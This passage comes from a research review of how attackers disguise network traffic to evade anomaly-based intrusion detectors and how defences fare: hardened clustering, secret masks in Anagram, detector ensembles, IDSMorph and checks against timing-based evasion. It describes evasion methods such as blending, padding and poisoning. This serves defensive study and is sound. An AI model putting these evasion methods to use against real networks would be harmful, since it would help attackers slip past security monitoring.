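subject to three conditions. The altered vector must lie within t of at least one centroid, no feature may change by more than its limit bⱼ, and every value must stay within the feature's possible range. The defender only needs to know whether a solution exists, because an attack counts as missed however large the permitted change is.

Anindya and Kantarcioglu tested this on KDD Cup 1999, a set of connection records from a simulated US Air Force network with 38 types of attack. They turned each category, such as a protocol, into a separate yes-or-no feature, which gave 123 features, and compressed these into 30 combinations that kept 99.5% of the variance. They trained the detector on 349,445 normal connections. They used another 10,000 normal connections and 10,000 attacks to choose k and t, and kept about 153,000 normal connections and 152,000 attacks for the test.

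The hardened versions were designed against an attacker who could change each numerical feature by 5%, 15% or 25% of its range, but could not change categories. The search covered 260 combinations of k and t. Solving the attacker's problem took about 70 milliseconds per attack, so one combination could take almost two hours and the whole search three weeks. Skipping clusters that seemed too far away for an attack to reach reduced the search to 48 hours. This shortcut is approximate because two attacks at the same distance from a cluster can differ in how much of that distance comes from features the attacker cannot change.

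In the test, the attacker knew 50 normal connections, picked the one nearest to each attack and moved the changeable features some fraction of the way towards it. The table gives the share of all connections that each detector classified correctly. (Bisecting k-means builds its clusters by repeatedly splitting one in two.)

| Detector | No disguise | Moved 40% | Moved 60% | Moved 80% | Moved 100% |
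|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means, ordinary | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| k-means, hardened for 5% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| k-means, hardened for 15% or 25% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Bisecting, ordinary | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Bisecting, hardened for 5% | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Bisecting, hardened for 15% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
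| Bisecting, hardened for 25% | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

When attacks moved 80% of the way, the accuracy of ordinary k-means fell to 0.52, while the hardened versions stayed at 0.88 to 0.96. Half of the test connections were normal, so a detector that accepted everything would score 0.50. Ordinary k-means therefore caught only about 4% to 8% of the attacks, and the hardened versions caught at least three quarters.

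### What the accuracy figures hide

The same balance between normal connections and attacks makes it impossible to work out the false-positive rate from the accuracy. An accuracy of 0.98 fits any rate from zero to about 4%, and on a network with a million normal connections a day, 4% would be 40,000 false alarms. Most of the detectors score 0.98 when attacks are not disguised, but this doesn't show that hardening leaves false positives unchanged, because two detectors whose accuracy rounds to 0.98 can differ by almost two percentage points in their false-positive rates.

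The search used equal weights and equal numbers of attacks and normal connections, so catching 101 more of the 10,000 attacks would outweigh 100 more false alarms among the 10,000 normal connections. On a network with a million normal connections and ten attacks a day, the same changes in rates would add 10,000 false alarms a day and catch one more attack every ten days. A defender could correct this by raising w, but Anindya and Kantarcioglu did not test how much of the benefit would remain.

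They also do not report which k and t the search chose, so the improvement may come from smaller balls, more balls or both. The bisecting version hardened for 5% scored exactly the same as the ordinary one, perhaps because the search chose the same settings for both.

The attacker in the test was weaker than the one in the game. They did not know the centroids or solve the optimisation problem, and they moved towards normal connections instead of a centroid. An attacker with 100 known connections did less damage than one with 50, leaving ordinary k-means with an accuracy of 0.81 instead of 0.52 at the 80% setting. With more connections to choose from, the nearest one is closer to the attack and may lie near the edge of a ball, so moving most of the way to it can leave the attack outside. A competent attacker would do at least as well with 100 connections as with 50, since they could ignore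 the extra ones.

On the other hand, the test attacker could exceed the limits of 5% to 25% for which the detectors had been hardened. The experiment therefore shows that allowing for alterations can help against a simple disguise, but not how the hardened detectors would perform against the attacker they were designed for. The defender also needs thousands of labelled attacks to choose k and t, which removes much of the appeal of a centroid detector, since it normally doesn't need labelled attacks.

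### Several small balls

Using more clusters can keep attacks out without adding false alarms. In the earlier example, normal events lie in two circles of radius 1 whose centres are 10 apart, so a single ball needs a radius of 6 to cover them. An attack 8 from the overall mean, at right angles to the line between the centres, has to move 2 to enter that ball. With a separate ball for each circle, the same attack has to move 8.4 to enter either one.

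However, the benefit depends on the attack's direction from the mean. An attack that lies on the line through the two centres, also 8 from the mean, has to move 2 in either case. Extra clusters stop the detector from accepting the empty space between groups of normal events, but they don't help against attacks that already lie next to one of the groups.

The main drawback of tighter detectors is that they need more calibration data. If each ball's radius is the (1 − α) quantile of distances in its own cluster, at most a share α of each kind of normal traffic raises an alarm, even when the mix of traffic changes. But verifying a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 normal events per cluster, and rare kinds of traffic may not have that many. ProvAgent, which gives each process name and port its own ball, still had a false-positive rate of 0.7%.

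### A lower limit on distance

Zhang and colleagues proposed a second radius so that a detector can also reject events too close to the centroid. With many features, adding this inner limit raises the outer limit only slightly. In the Gaussian case with 100 features, an operator with a false-positive target of 0.1% can allot half of the false alarms to each limit. The detector then accepts distances from 7.7 to 12.4, instead of everything up to 12.2. With two features, the same rule accepts distances from 0.03 to 3.9, so the inner limit excludes too little to be useful.

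*Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology* (2017) offers a precedent from image recognition. It builds on the observation that images altered to fool a classifier tended to resemble all the classes more than ordinary images did. Its test averages an image's similarity over all classes and flags the image if the average is more than one standard deviation above the mean for ordinary images. If the averages for ordinary images follow a Gaussian distribution, the test flags 16% of them, a false-positive rate far too high for network intrusion detection.

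No one seems to have published a test of an intrusion detector with a lower limit on distance from the mean. Such a limit might catch packets like the longest ones that Fogla and colleagues blended, whose byte frequencies were almost identical to the mean. But an attacker who knows about the limit can copy the byte frequencies of one real packet instead, or stop blending once the packet is just inside the outer radius.

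### Keeping part of the detector secret

Fogla and colleagues thought their attack worked partly because the attacker knew the whole model. They suggested choosing some features at random, an idea they credit to a conversation with Stolfo, whose group built a version of it into Anagram.

Anagram records which n-grams occurred in training, without counting them or computing a centroid, and scores a packet by the share of its n-grams that are new. Wang and colleagues compared it with a version that used n-gram frequencies, on traffic to a Columbia University web server. With five-byte n-grams and every test attack detected, Anagram had a false-positive rate of 0.006%, compared with 0.089% for the frequency version.

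They then tested Anagram against blended attacks padded with long web addresses from the target site, which contain only familiar n-grams. The attack's code still made up at least 15% to 20% of each packet's n-grams, and Anagram detected every variant. In the worst case, with the longest packets, detection required a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, some 16 times the rate for undisguised attacks. The attacker knew what sort of padding Anagram would accept, but did not try to rewrite the code in familiar n-grams.

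The secret part is a pattern, or mask, that divides each packet in two. Anagram scores the two sections separately and uses the higher score. If an attack makes up 18% of a packet and the mask puts all of it in one half, it makes up 36% of that half. An attacker who does not know the mask cannot tell where to put the padding.

The gain may be small for longer pieces of code. In the tests, the mask was about 100 bytes long and repeated along the packet. A continuous 200-byte piece of code would span two repeats of the mask, so each part of the packet would get its proportional share of the code, and neither part would look much more suspicious than the whole packet.

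Wang and colleagues tried ten masks for each length of n-gram. On average, the false-positive rates were similar to those without a mask, but they varied more, especially for short n-grams. The tests used the ordinary attacks, not ones disguised to beat the mask, and the researchers assumed that an attacker could not discover it. That assumption may not hold, because *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* (Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues, 2015) describes attacks that recover another detector's secret key.

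An attacker could also put a single instruction in each packet and fill the rest with normal data. To detect this, Anagram would have to flag almost any packet with a new n-gram. Wang and colleagues estimated that this would flag 10% to 25% of all packets, and argued that even this rate could be acceptable if no person had to check the alarms. The flagged requests would go to a shadow server, a closely monitored copy of the real one that answers harmless requests slightly more slowly and detects attacks by their effects.

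The Anagram paper estimates that if the shadow server is 20% slower, sending it 10% of harmless requests would add about 1% to the average response time. The paper's formula actually gives 2%, which is still small. A shadow server would also let an operator use a much smaller radius with a centroid detector. However, the researchers had not yet built the complete system with Anagram.

### Several detectors voting

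An attacker facing an ensemble must evade several detectors at once. Perdisci and colleagues built one from 11 detectors, each counting pairs of bytes separated by a different number of other bytes, from zero to ten. Each detector combines the 65,536 possible pairs into a few dozen groups and learns a flexible boundary around normal traffic with a one-class support vector machine, a method related to the fitted ball. The ensemble flags a packet if at least six of the 11 detectors do.

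| Detector | False-positive rate | Attacks detected, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| PAYL, single bytes | 4.02% | 18 |
| PAYL-style detector, byte pairs | 11.3% | 17 |
| Ensemble of 11 | 0.004% | 17 |
| Ensemble of 11 | 0.07% | 17 |
| Ensemble of 11 | 0.49% | 18 |

The ensemble detected the blending attack with about an eighth of PAYL's false alarms. But over the four test days, it detected the other 17 attacks with only about 50 false alarms, and detecting the blending attack as well raised that number to somewhere between 980 and 6,500.

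The 11 detectors were far from independent. If each one flagged a random 1% of normal packets, six or more would flag the same packet less than once in a billion packets. In the test, when each detector had a target of 1%, the ensemble flagged 0.49%. The detectors evidently flagged the same harmless packets, so an attacker may not have to solve 11 separate problems.

Perdisci and colleagues also combined 11 mean-based detectors that used PAYL's distance, but voting among them did worse than the best single detector, probably because they all made similar mistakes. That best detector counted adjacent pairs in only ten groups and caught all 18 attacks at a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, which was better than the ensemble. They still preferred the ensemble because they expected an attacker to adapt easily to a single detector.

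They did not test either detector against an attacker who had adapted to it. They argue that to evade most of the ensemble, an attack would have to match normal traffic in runs of seven bytes, which is much harder than matching pairs. This is plausible, but the only blended attack in the test was designed for a different detector. Fogla and colleagues had also warned that each added model requires more computation, and that too many features can make a detector overfit its training data and make more errors.

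### Evidence from other connections

A disguised connection can look normal while the computer behind it behaves unusually. *IDSMorph* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that uses this difference. It reads only the size, timing and direction of packets, so it also works on encrypted traffic.

IDSMorph groups connections by service, such as a particular website, and a neural network turns each connection into a vector. Within each group, IDSMorph finds the largest cluster and uses its mean as the centre of normal activity. It does this at four levels: connections to one service, connections to similar services on other servers, each client's behaviour towards one service, and each client's behaviour across all services. It flags a connection that is too far from the centre at any level.

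This rule is stricter than a majority vote. An attacker has to stay within every available threshold, but any one of them can cause a false alarm. If each threshold has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the combined rate can reach 0.4%.

Fu and colleagues measured each part's contribution by removing it. F1 fell by 29.85 points out of 100 when they replaced the separate centres with a single one, and by 13.31 when they removed the information about interactions between clients and services. The first result is strong evidence that one shared centre models a varied network poorly, although F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms into one score.

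They also tested several disguises. Performance fell by less than 2 points when attackers with full knowledge of normal traffic imitated its packets, and by less than 3 when they also imitated the observed behaviour of legitimate users. There is no sign that these attackers calculated the distances IDSMorph uses and searched for a way to stay below all the thresholds. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who coordinates the imitation across services may succeed.

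IDSMorph then ran for a month in a research organisation's network, where a team of testers chose their own attacks and timing. It detected all of their attacks with a precision of 0.9999, so almost every alarm was real. Fu and colleagues give no false-positive rate. The network produced 2.268 billion traffic records, of which less than 0.0005% were malicious or anomalous. Fu and colleagues may have calculated the precision on a smaller sample, but if it covers all of this traffic, there was about one false alarm in the month, which is about a twentieth of the rate Heberlein considered probably unrealistic.

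Using many centres has other drawbacks. IDSMorph cannot assess connections to a service until it has processed enough of them, and it built 37,687 reference centres at the start of the deployment. It also updates the centres from current traffic, without the limit on false alarms that Kloft and Laskov used to stop poisoning. An attacker who supplies the largest cluster at every relevant level can therefore define what is normal, and Fu and colleagues list sustained poisoning as an unsolved problem.

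### Looking for traces of the disguise

The remaining option is to leave the detector unchanged and look for signs that someone has altered its input. Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) do this in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* for an attack called PANDA. The attack changes only the time between packets to evade an autoencoder that scores traffic by its reconstruction error.

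Their first check measures how much of the autoencoder's error comes from timing. The attacker changes only the timing, so the errors concentrate there, and the check flags a group of 235 packets if timing accounts for at least 16% of the total error. It caught 99.7% of 39,058 altered groups and wrongly flagged two of the same number of unaltered groups, or 0.005%. The second check uses a small autoencoder trained only on normal timing. It caught 98.6% of 1,342 altered groups and wrongly flagged one of 1,342 unaltered groups.

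Some detection rates were well below the averages. For one smart light bulb, the first check caught only 28% of disguised port scans and 24% of disguised attempts to identify running services. The false-positive rates may not describe normal traffic. There are exactly as many unaltered groups as altered ones, which suggests that the unaltered groups were largely the same attacks before they were disguised.

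The disguise was also mostly lost when Bunzel and Siwakoti saved the altered traffic as packets. They had to round the times to whole microseconds and keep them in order, and the original detector's scores returned almost to their undisguised values. They tested the first check on the versions in memory, which real packets could not reproduce exactly. The second check worked on the saved packets, which had already lost much of the disguise.

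Both checks depend on knowing which fields the attacker changes. Bunzel and Siwakoti assumed that the attacker did not know about the checks, and accepted that an attacker who altered other fields could evade them. They left tests against an informed attacker to future work.

The same idea would work differently with a centroid detector. If an attacker moves every feature the same fraction of the way to the mean, each feature keeps its share of the squared distance, so there is no such trace. A trace appears when some features are fixed. In the earlier example of an exploit 0.179 radii outside the ball, the fixed features accounted for half of the squared distance. Their share rises to 70% once the attacker has moved the other features just far enough to enter the ball. A check for this imbalance would raise false alarms, because some harmless connections also differ from the mean mainly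 in features that an attacker could not change.
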